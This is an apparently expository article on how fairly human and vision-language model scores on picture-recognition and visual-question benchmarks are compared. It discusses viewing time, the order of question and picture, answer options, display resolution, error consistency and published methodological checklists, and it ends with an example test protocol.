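The nearest thing to an eye movement is a tool that lets a model crop or enlarge part of the picture. o4-mini was steadily more accurate the longer it used such tools, though it used them on only 30% of questions. Even this differs from giving a person a longer view, because a person loses both the input and time to process it when a mask replaces the picture, while a network with fewer steps or tokens still has every pixel. A closer equivalent would be to feed the picture to a network with loops for a few steps, replace it with a mask, and then ask for an answer.

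## The same visual questions under four viewing conditions

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave people and 20 models the same 960 questions about pictures. They varied how long people saw each picture and whether people read the question before or after it. People's average score ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%, depending on the condition. Thirteen models beat the lowest of these averages and only six beat the highest, so for seven models, whether they beat people depended on the viewing condition. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

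### Human scores in 101 benchmark papers

The study uses visual question answering, in which a person or model answers a written question about a picture. Researchers who publish a set of such questions often include a human score, and others use that score to call a model "near human" or "superhuman". To find out how much is known about these scores, Kang and colleagues reviewed the 101 papers behind the benchmarks that VLMEvalKit, a software package for testing vision-language models, included in January 2026. GPT-4o located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the original paper.

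Fifty-two papers gave no human score. Of the other 49, 28 did not state how many people took the test, only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, nobody can repeat the human tests or work out whether the people had a harder task than the models. The researchers point out that the gaps don't show that the tests were careless.

### Short or long view, question before or after

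Kang and colleagues took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks. These include questions about how two objects relate, which of two captions fits a picture, and small details in large photographs. The benchmarks offer between two and five answers per question, so they kept only the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random. Guessing would therefore score 50% on every benchmark.

| Condition | Picture in view | Question first appears | Human score | Models above people |
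|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the picture | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | No limit | After the picture | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | No limit | Before the picture | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

A mask followed the picture in all four conditions, and people then had unlimited time to answer. The human scores come from 100 online participants, who each answered 240 questions. Every question received four to nine answers in each condition. Another 20 people took the test in a laboratory, and another 33 took a later version with more answer options.

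Reading the question first raised people's score by 5.2 points when they had unlimited time, but by only 1.8 points when they saw the picture for 80 ms. Someone who knows the question is about a clock's colour has no time to look for the clock in 80 ms. People who read the question afterwards also have to remember the whole scene without knowing which part will matter.

The effect of the conditions varied by benchmark. The difference between a glimpse and guided search was 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, but 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, where people choose between two captions.

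Guided search is the closest of the four conditions to what a model does, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard for comparisons. It is still harder than the model's task, because the picture had disappeared by the time people answered and they could not check their answers against it, whereas a model has the picture and the options together. Without a time limit, the median viewing time was only 1.8 to 2.7 seconds, and people might have looked for longer if they had a stronger incentive to answer correctly.

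### The models that change sides

Nearly all of the change in the ranking comes from viewing time. When people saw the picture for 80 ms, 13 models outscored them, whether or not people had read the question first. With unlimited time, seven models outscored people who had not read the question first, but InternVL2.5-1B did so by only 0.1 points. Reading it first put people ahead of that model.

The seven models whose position relative to people depends on the viewing conditions scored between 68.9% and 75.9%. They include two versions of LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and all came out in 2025 or earlier. The number of such models depends on which ones the researchers tested. If they had tested only the two from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna (88.4%), the viewing conditions would not have changed whether people or models were ahead.

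Six dual encoders, which process the picture and the answers separately and pick the closest match, are at the bottom of the ranking. They scored between 57% and 64%, below people in every condition. One of them, CoCa, scored 59% here, although it beat people by six points in Kul and Wills's test with nine household objects.

A side experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests why. They gave CoCa and three other dual encoders two-option questions from four other benchmarks. The networks averaged 96% at naming flowers and 99% at naming the main object in a picture. On two benchmarks that test things like counting and spatial relations, they averaged 53% and 52%, which is close to guessing. How CoCa compares with people depends much more on the kind of question than on how long people see the picture.

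The other 14 models are autoregressive, meaning that they pass the picture and the question to a language model, which writes the answer piece by piece. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, led people by 26.6 points after a glimpse but by only 12.5 points in guided search. Google DeepMind describes it in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) as designed for cost-effective use at scale, so more expensive models may do better still.

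The 81% for guided search is an average over individual answers, and people do considerably better as a group. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that most people in guided search got right, and no model correctly answered more than 71 of the questions that most people missed. Gemini's lead over a majority vote is therefore at most 43 questions, or 4.5 points. Kang and colleagues count tied votes as correct, and giving ties half credit would raise this limit to about six points. With either way of counting ties, a vote among about six people removes roughly half or more of Gemini's lead over the individual average. Many individual errors were probably lapses or unlucky guesses on questions that people can generally answer.

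### Two options or the original list

Cutting every question to two options simplified comparison between the benchmarks but also made the questions easier. Kang and colleagues took 192 questions from the four benchmarks with longer lists of options, restored the original options (four per question on average), and tested 33 new people. The table compares the new participants' scores with those of the main study's participants on the same questions.

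| | Two options | Original options |
|---|---|---|
| People, glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| People, cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| People, free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| People, guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| 14 autoregressive models, average | 74.9% | 56.5% |
| Six dual encoders, average | 50.6% | 24.1% |

People lost 16 to 21 points, and the two groups of models lost 18 and 26. Fewer lucky guesses could account for nearly all of the drop in people's scores. If a person either knows the answer or guesses, someone who scores 73.6% with two options knows 47% of the answers and would score about 60% with four options. This calculation comes within three points of people's actual score in all four conditions.

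The autoregressive models' accuracy fell more than the calculation predicts, to an average of 56.5% rather than about 62%, so the extra wrong options seem to have misled some of them. Qwen2.5-3B went from eight points above people in guided search to more than six points below. One other model also fell behind, leaving six models ahead of guided search on these questions instead of eight. The dual encoders' 26-point drop means very little because they scored at chance with both sets of options.

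Viewing conditions affected people's scores by a similar amount in both formats. People scored 14.4 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse when they had two options, and 16.7 points higher when they had the original options.

### Details too small for the screen

Wu and Xie (2023) created V* to test whether models can find small details in large, crowded photographs, which average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. The published human score for V* is 98.95%, but people answered only 60.6% of the questions correctly in guided search, and after a glimpse they were guessing.

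Kang and colleagues showed people pictures at most 6.7 inches wide, with no way to zoom in. The laboratory monitor had 1,920 pixels across 21.25 inches, so the largest pictures were about 600 pixels wide. At that size, a detail 20 pixels wide in an average V* photograph shrinks to about five pixels. Some models received sharper pictures than people did. Llama 3.2, for example, can divide a photograph into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. Other models received less detail, including LLaVA-1.5, which shrinks every picture to 336 pixels across.

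The questions that people missed fit this explanation. For the 11 strongest autoregressive models, the researchers collected the questions that a model got right and most people in guided search got wrong. Of these questions, 76% came from V*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, three benchmarks that make up only 30% of the test. All 11 models solved 18 questions that at most half of the people got right, and nine of those came from V*.

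However, enlarging the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised people's scores by only 2.7 points. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because many targets were too small at every size they used. A test in which people could zoom in would settle this, but the study did not include one.

The display can explain only part of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 12.5-point lead over people in guided search. V* supplies a tenth of the questions, so even if Gemini answered all of them correctly, they would account for at most four of those points. Gemini must therefore lead by at least nine points on the other nine benchmarks combined. Some of that lead could also come from small details, particularly in MME-RealWorld.

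Two other benchmarks in the study have published human scores. On Winoground, the published score is 89.5%, close to the 87.5% that people scored in guided search. On MMVP, the published score is 95.7%, compared with 82.5% in guided search. The real difference on MMVP is probably larger, because people earned credit in the published score only when they answered both questions in a pair correctly. People who get 82.5% of single questions right would get both right about 68% of the time if their errors were unrelated.

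### Do models miss the same questions as people?

Kang and colleagues also compared each model's errors with those of people in each condition. They counted the questions that the model got right and the majority of people got wrong, or the reverse, and divided this by the number expected if the model's errors were unrelated to people's. This ratio is roughly 1 minus error consistency (κ), so a lower ratio means more shared errors. SigLIP, one of the dual encoders, disagreed with the majority of people in the glimpse condition on about 370 questions, compared with about 430 expected from its accuracy alone, which gives a ratio of 0.87.

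Five of the six dual encoders were most like people who glimpsed the picture, and the sixth was most like people in the cued glimpse. Of the 14 autoregressive models, eight, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were most like people in guided search, and three were most like people in free viewing. The three least accurate were most like people in one of the two 80 ms conditions.

Low accuracy can make a dual encoder's answers match those of people who only glimpsed the picture. A model that gets mainly the easy questions right will tend to agree with these people, since they also get mainly the easy ones right. The match is therefore not enough to show that processing a picture before receiving the question limits dual encoders to its gist.

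To test this, the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. This kept the model's accuracy and the general effect of difficulty, but removed any closer match with people. After shuffling, every model looked more like people who had glimpsed the picture. Except for CoCa, the six dual encoders were no more glimpse-like than their shuffled versions, so their resemblance to glimpsing people is about what accuracy and difficulty predict. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including all the strongest, resembled people in guided search more than their shuffled versions did.

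In a second check, the researchers paired four dual encoders with four strong autoregressive models. For each of the 16 pairs, they removed questions that only the autoregressive model had answered correctly until the two models' accuracies matched. In eight pairs, the dual encoder then most resembled people who had only glimpsed the picture, and in the other eight it most resembled people in free viewing. People in both conditions saw the picture before the question, so this order may matter more to the resemblance than the short view. The autoregressive model still most resembled people in guided search in only six pairs, so part of that resemblance also came from its higher accuracy.

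The models used the pictures as well as the wording of the questions. Without the picture, their accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%. The difference between the two types of model remained when the researchers looked only at questions that a model had missed without the picture.

The models' agreement with people is modest. The highest κ between a model and a human majority was about 0.4, whereas one person in guided search had a κ of 0.63 with the majority of the others. It is also uncertain which viewing condition each model matches best. The number of autoregressive models closest to guided search ranged from four to 11, depending on how the researchers handled tied votes and measured agreement. The data support a difference between the two types of model much better than a claim about any single model. Even a reliable match would show only that a model and people fail on the same questions,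 which they could do for different reasons.

When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B far fewer pieces of visual information per picture, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Its errors became most like those of people in free viewing, rather than those of people who had only glimpsed the picture.

### Telling a model that it has only glimpsed the picture

If a model could imitate a person who saw the picture for 80 ms, researchers might not need to test people in every condition. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer. In one version, they told the models that the person saw the picture for only 80 ms, then saw a mask, before reading the question.

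The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers, but on average the resulting predictions were slightly further from the answers of people in the stated condition than the model's ordinary answers were. A model's accuracy varied by at most three points across the four descriptions, while people's accuracy varied by 14 points across the four viewing conditions. The 12 models did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Luna.

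Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, found the same problem with newer models, using blur instead of a short view. The photographs and human answers came from Geirhos and colleagues (2021), who had four people name blurred objects after seeing them for 200 ms. Chen tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, once with the blurred photograph and once with a clear one plus a description of a person whose eyesight was equally blurry.

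The description had no effect on accuracy in any of the 14 models. At the strongest blur, people were guessing, while models given the matching description still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photograph itself lowered accuracy in every model, and in seven of them the loss was as large as it was in people. Chen looked inside three of the models and found that the description had left the information about the object intact.

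Chen asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to estimate how accurately people with a given eyesight would name the objects. The models predicted 80% to 98% of the accuracy that people actually lost to blur. A model can therefore help to predict people's average score when an effect is well known, but its answers to single pictures cannot replace a person's.

Chen tested models that answer in words, which the experiments with eight and 16 categories did not include. On the blurred photographs, κ between such a model and people reached 0.35, close to the 0.40 between two people. The study had only four human observers, so this is an early sign that the mismatch between models' errors and people's may be shrinking, at least for blur.

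### Where the models of 2026 stand

Other studies from 2026 cover stronger models and a wider range of tasks, though few control how people see the pictures. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six general-purpose systems and compared them with human scores reported for the same benchmarks. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six on most tasks:

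| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| Reading text in pictures | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |
| Locating objects in 3D scenes | 95.0 | 73.8 |

The human scores come from separate tests, so small differences mean little. The 22-point human lead in recognition also calls for caution. The human figure matches the published score for V*, one of the benchmarks Rasheed and colleagues used, so it probably comes from there. People without zoom scored 38 points lower on V* questions in the study by Kang and colleagues, even though they had only two options.

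People still score much higher than models on some tests when both answer the same questions. *GestaltBench* (2026) measures whether an observer can combine separate local cues into a whole. On a set of 60 questions, scored the same way for both groups, two people averaged 66.7% and three models scored between 18% and 30%. Two people is a very small sample, but the average for all seven participants, across this set and a second one, was almost the same.

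The gap was even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require an observer to return to the picture repeatedly. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Viewing conditions are very unlikely to account for gaps of this size, because the largest effect Kang and colleagues found on any benchmark was 24 points. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.5 and may do better.

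Claude Fable 5 does much better at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and models did this task and were scored the same way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the average young adult in both accuracy and sensitivity (d′).

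## Proposed rules for a fair comparison

If a change in viewing conditions can move seven of 20 models from scoring below people to scoring above them, researchers need a reason to choose one set of conditions over another. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed rules for this since about 2020. Many of the rules come from research on infants and animals, who often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

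### What a system knows and what it does

Firestone starts from the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip.

Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, babies looked longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, so they did know something about gravity. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tract can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs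 and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone proposes three ways to apply this reasoning to people and networks:

- Limit machines like humans. Elsayed and colleagues did this when they put a model of the eye in front of their networks. Some alterations that fool ordinary networks are too small to change a single pixel on a normal screen, so people never receive them at all.
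- Limit humans like machines. Examples are a brief view, or a choice among the network's own labels, as in the experiments with fooling images. People could also give a ranked list of names, as networks do. One person may call Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another "marble", though each would have given the other's answer second.
- Give each a task that suits it. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water, children stickers and adults money. Paying all three in money would be identical treatment, but it would not be the same test.

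Firestone doesn't expect a single experiment to do all of this. Researchers who claim a deep difference should either remove such obstacles or explain why they don't matter.

Firestone's example of a difference that survives this scrutiny is judging whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks on such problems, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed about six examples, but the best network failed to learn it from a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so none of the three remedies seemed likely to help.

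But this difference depended on which networks the researchers had tested. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a larger network, ResNet-50, reached high accuracy on all the same-or-different problems in the original set after 28,000 examples. It had already trained on ImageNet, much as people come to the test with years of visual experience. Firestone had acknowledged that another test might show this ability. Testing a few small networks, even under fair conditions, can't support a claim about networks in general.

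### Five checks

Funke and colleagues give researchers five things to check:

1. Isolate the property in question. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in scores doesn't reveal its cause.
2. Align the conditions for both sides, and state the differences that remain. Viewing time, for example, has no direct equivalent in a network without memory.
3. Separate what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary. A network that succeeds in one way doesn't show that people use the same way, or that no other would work.
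4. Test whether the result holds for other pictures and tasks.
5. Resist human bias. Researchers tend to assume that a task requires whatever a person would do to solve it.

An experiment with line drawings shows why the last check matters. The task was to tell closed outlines from outlines with a gap, among other scattered lines. A person would presumably do this by following the line round. People were right 88% of the time and ResNet-50 99.95%, but the network's high score does not show that it followed the line too. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones. BagNet scored close to 90% even though it can use only small patches of a picture. It had learned to treat a short line with a loose end as a sign of an open outline, which usually worked because the researchers had made all the scattered lines longer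 than one patch.

### The recognition gap

Funke and colleagues also re-examined a 2016 study by Ullman, Assif and colleagues of how little of a photograph people need to recognise an object. The 2016 study cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until fewer than half of the participants could name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly at the last step. If 90% of people recognise one patch and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for networks on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the networks lacked.

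The patches came from a search for the point where people fail, and a network may fail at a different point. Suppose people can recognise a pair of glasses in a patch 40 pixels wide but no smaller, and a network needs 60 pixels. Going from 40 to 38 pixels would sharply reduce people's recognition rate. The network would fail at both sizes, so the gap between its two recognition rates would be close to zero. The gap would also be close to zero if the network could recognise the glasses at both sizes.

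Funke and colleagues therefore ran a similar search using BagNet's answers. They started with a photograph that the network classified correctly, made smaller or coarser versions, and kept the one for which the network gave the correct label the highest probability. They repeated this until that probability was below 0.5 for every further version. On the photographs from 2016, the average gap at that point was 0.99. For the picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

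The network's recognition therefore also drops suddenly, so the sudden drop in people is no longer evidence for a special human process. People and networks still need different patches. The network's gap of 0.99 doesn't show that it is more sensitive than people, because the two gaps measure different things. The human gap is the difference in the share of people who recognize each patch, and the drop is less steep because some people fail sooner than others. The network's gap comes from the probabilities of a single network, which are often close to 0 or 1. A single person who recognized one patch and failed on the next would have a gap of 1.

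Several experiments on whole pictures select their images in a way that favours one side, such as choosing poses because one network fails on them, or photographs because eight volunteers agree on the name.

### Which human to compare with

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against comparing machines with an idealised person. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means treating human behaviour as the standard for an ability while exaggerating how well people do. In some animal studies, researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind a clear plastic screen. People who assume that human reasoning needs no support from its surroundings are likely to overlook this difference.

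Some of the human scores for picture recognition have a similar problem. The "optimistic" annotator of 2014 combined the answers of two people, and the published human score on V* is far above what people achieved when they could not zoom in. A network can score below these figures and still do better than most people would on the same test.

Buckner also questions how critics count human experience. At ten to twelve images per second, roughly the frame rate of human vision, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. Critics treat these views as a single example, so the infant seems to need far fewer examples than a network, which needs thousands. Buckner adds the brain's replay of memories during sleep and arrives at tens of thousands of views. That count is generous, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and provide less information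 than photographs of different toys. Even so, the estimate weakens the objection that retraining a network's last layer gives it practice that people never had.

The opposite mistake is to compare machines with a person at a disadvantage. Someone who sees a photograph for 80 ms on a small screen represents human vision no better than an idealised expert does.

### Checklists for the human score

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, focus on testing people. They recommend that researchers show people and networks the same pictures, run a small pilot, and check participants' equipment and attention. Researchers should also report how much people varied, for example with a 95% confidence interval. Participants should come from outside the research team, because team members have their own ideas about how to do the task. The 2020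 ImageNet test did not meet this last recommendation, as its five participants had all co-written the paper. In practice, though, few outsiders would train on pictures of terriers and monkeys for as long as they did.

Cowley and colleagues' own experiment shows that a careful human test is not enough to make a comparison fair. People and a network saw five examples of each of five kinds of computer-generated object, then one example of a new kind, and had to classify further objects. On difficult trials, the network led by eight points on the five familiar kinds and trailed by 34 points on the new one. The network compared each object with its stored examples, and Cowley and colleagues blame its low score on its poor handling of the unequal number of examples per kind. A different rule for comparing the examples might have reduced the human lead considerably.

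Other checklists are mainly about reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote theirs for tests of whether AI systems could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the part on human scores applies equally well to pictures. It covers four points:

- who the participants were and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with statistics
- how their test differed from the machine's
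- what the researchers did to get people's best performance, such as instructions or payment

Developers who give no human score should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. A weak study, such as one with only two tired participants, could therefore meet the standard by disclosing its weaknesses.

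Kang and colleagues add recommendations specific to vision. Researchers should show the question first, let people view the picture at their own pace, and use the same items, options and scoring for people and models. If a task depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in, or the researchers should label the score as limited by the display. The report should give the viewing time, the order of question and picture, the picture's size and resolution, the viewing distance and the answer format. It should also state how many people answered each item and how much they agreed. Kang and colleagues don't regard their standard condition as a ceiling on human performance.

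### Where the rules conflict

Kang and colleagues want people and networks to do the same task, while Firestone sometimes prefers a different task for each. Animal researchers have faced this choice for decades. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, call the two options "equally problematic". Two species may understand an identical task differently, but if researchers adapt the task to each species, they can't tell whether the species or the change explains the result. For example, when apes had to use a tool to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap, they learned much faster if they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

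Conditions can also look equal and still be harder for one side. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a test of complicated sentences in which people outperformed language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to answer without any examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better. With pictures, people often have the harder task, because they can forget some of the labels on a list of 1,000 even when the network is given the same list.

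Researchers can use what psychologists call systematic variation, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* explains as changing one possible cause at a time and checking whether the difference between the groups persists. If people outperform the networks with both a short list and a long one, the length of the list doesn't explain their lead.

This can never rule out every explanation. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who raised the problem in 1965, and a later writer who pointed out that nobody has a complete list of the conditions that might matter. The paper replies that some conditions are much more plausible causes than others. For picture recognition, the conditions to start with are viewing time, the number of labels and the choice of wrong options, because experiments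 have shown that each can change human scores or people's agreement with a network by more than ten points.

### Choosing settings by purpose

Many of these conflicts are easier to settle once researchers say what the comparison is for. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match or exceed people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which share people's errors and doubts. A network could be either without being the other. A comparison can test for either property, or it can help decide whether a network should do a particular job.

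| Purpose | Viewing conditions | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: does the network work like human vision? | Several short times with a mask, and a long view | Short list that people can use quickly | Which pictures each side gets wrong, at similar accuracy |
| Capability: which side can recognise more? | No time limit, with zoom | List that both sides can use fully | Accuracy |
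| Use: which side does this job better? | Same as in the job | Same as in the job | Cost of the errors |

A short view is useful for studying mechanism because it changes human processing in a way researchers can interpret, even if a mask doesn't cleanly isolate the forward pass. In a test of capability, it only lowers the human score, so a network that beats people at 80 ms has only been shown to beat people whose viewing time was restricted.

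Unlimited time is fair even to a network that processes each picture once, because the experimenter hasn't imposed that limit. The network has the whole picture, and waiting longer would not change its answer. Some models can use more computation, by writing out their reasoning or enlarging part of the picture, and a test of capability should let them. A model that must answer at once may fail even if it has the ability. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to a student who has to do mathematics without pen and paper.

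For the third purpose, neither side needs ideal conditions. Suppose a nature reserve wants to sort photographs from automatic cameras. A fair human score comes from testing its own staff as they use their field guide, take their usual time per picture, and choose among the species that live there. Missing a rare animal may matter much more than confusing two common ones. Whether the network's errors resemble human ones matters only if the resemblance affects how well staff can catch them.

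For tests of human-likeness, Ying and colleagues recommend collecting the full range of people's answers instead of one majority label, and asking each person how confident they are. Many tests of capability would not need either step. On nine text benchmarks, an average of only 69.7% of people's answers matched the official labels. For questions about humour or morality, this suggests there may be no single right answer. If people mistake a photographed jug for a vase, however, the photographer can usually confirm the right answer.

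### A protocol for one claim

Suppose researchers want to test the claim "this network recognises objects better than people". This is a claim about capability, and it needs narrowing, for example to everyday objects in photographs and to adults without special training. The test could work as follows, though the numbers are only examples.

The label set has 50 everyday names in groups of similar things, such as mug, bowl, jug and vase, so that the wrong options are plausible. If the names were all very different, noticing that an object is round and hollow might be enough to identify it. People can also press "cannot tell", which Borji includes to separate recognition from lucky guesses. A network always gives an answer, so people who press the button should then guess. The guess counts towards their accuracy, and the button presses record how often they were unsure.

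The researchers take 1,000 new photographs, 20 for each name. The photographers record what each object is, so the labels don't depend on anyone recognising it later. The researchers crop each picture to the object, for both people and networks, to avoid arguments about which object to name. Two reviewers who have not seen any answers remove only faulty pictures and note where more than one name is acceptable. Nobody removes a picture because people disagree about it or because a network fails on it.

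People and networks get the same 100 practice pictures, which are separate from the test pictures and come with the right answers. People use them to learn the list of names and how to distinguish similar objects, such as jugs and vases. For a network with fixed outputs, the researchers use them to choose whether to add or average the probabilities of the classes under each name. They make this choice before the main test and report the score under both rules. A vision-language model gets the 50 names and the practice examples in its instructions. If it gives a name that is not on the list, the researchers convert it to the closest listed name, but they also report a strict score that counts such answers as wrong. They report results separately for a network with a retrained last layer.

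In the main test, the picture stays on the screen beside the list until the person answers. People can zoom in and have no deadline, and a small bonus for accuracy discourages them from rushing. Two other groups see each picture for 50 or 200 ms, followed by a mask, and also have no deadline. Their scores show how much people gain from a longer look but don't count towards the verdict.

People take the test on a computer, not a phone. At the start, they adjust a rectangle on the screen to the size of a credit card so that the software can control the size of the pictures, as Kang and colleagues' participants did. If the network shrinks every picture to 336 pixels across, another group of people sees the shrunken versions. If people outperform the network on the full-size pictures but not on the shrunken ones, the difference in resolution probably explains their lead.

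The number of pictures matters as much as the number of people. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* treats comparing species as a sampling problem, which applies to the test material as well as to the animals. A network that scores 90% on 1,000 pictures has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, however many people take part. If people vary as much as they did in Kul and Wills's online experiment (a standard deviation of 13.5 points), the average for 200 people has a similar margin. When the two errors are combined, a lead of less than about three points would not be enough to show which is more accurate. Each of the 200 people could see 250 pictures, which would take about 40 minutes at ten seconds each and give 50 answers per picture.

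Comparing errors requires a different sample. Perception researchers often test a few people many times to learn about patterns within each observer. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), for example, 20 people each did 300 trials with pictures that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit. For a reliable measure of error consistency (κ), each person should see all 1,000 pictures, and the pictures should be hard enough that people get about a quarter wrong.

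The researchers should decide before the test which data to exclude. The duck–rabbit study dropped answers that took less than 150 ms or more than five seconds. In this comparison the lower limit makes sense, but the upper one would remove the careful answers that unlimited time is meant to allow. The researchers can include a few very easy pictures to identify people who are not paying attention. They should also report the results with those people included, since removing low scorers raises the human average.

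An answer from a person or a network is right if it matches any acceptable name. The report gives the average score for each of the 50 names as well as the overall score, because a network could lead overall by doing very well on a few names. It also states what share of people the network beats, and how the network compares with the majority answer for each picture. Publishing the pictures, the individual answers and the exact version of the network would let others rescore the test if they find faulty labels.

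A network that leads the average participant by five points, on most of the names, would support the claim for these kinds of object. If the participants' majority answer still beats the network, much of the network's lead comes from individual mistakes that other people would correct. The researchers should then claim only that the network is better than a typical person working alone.
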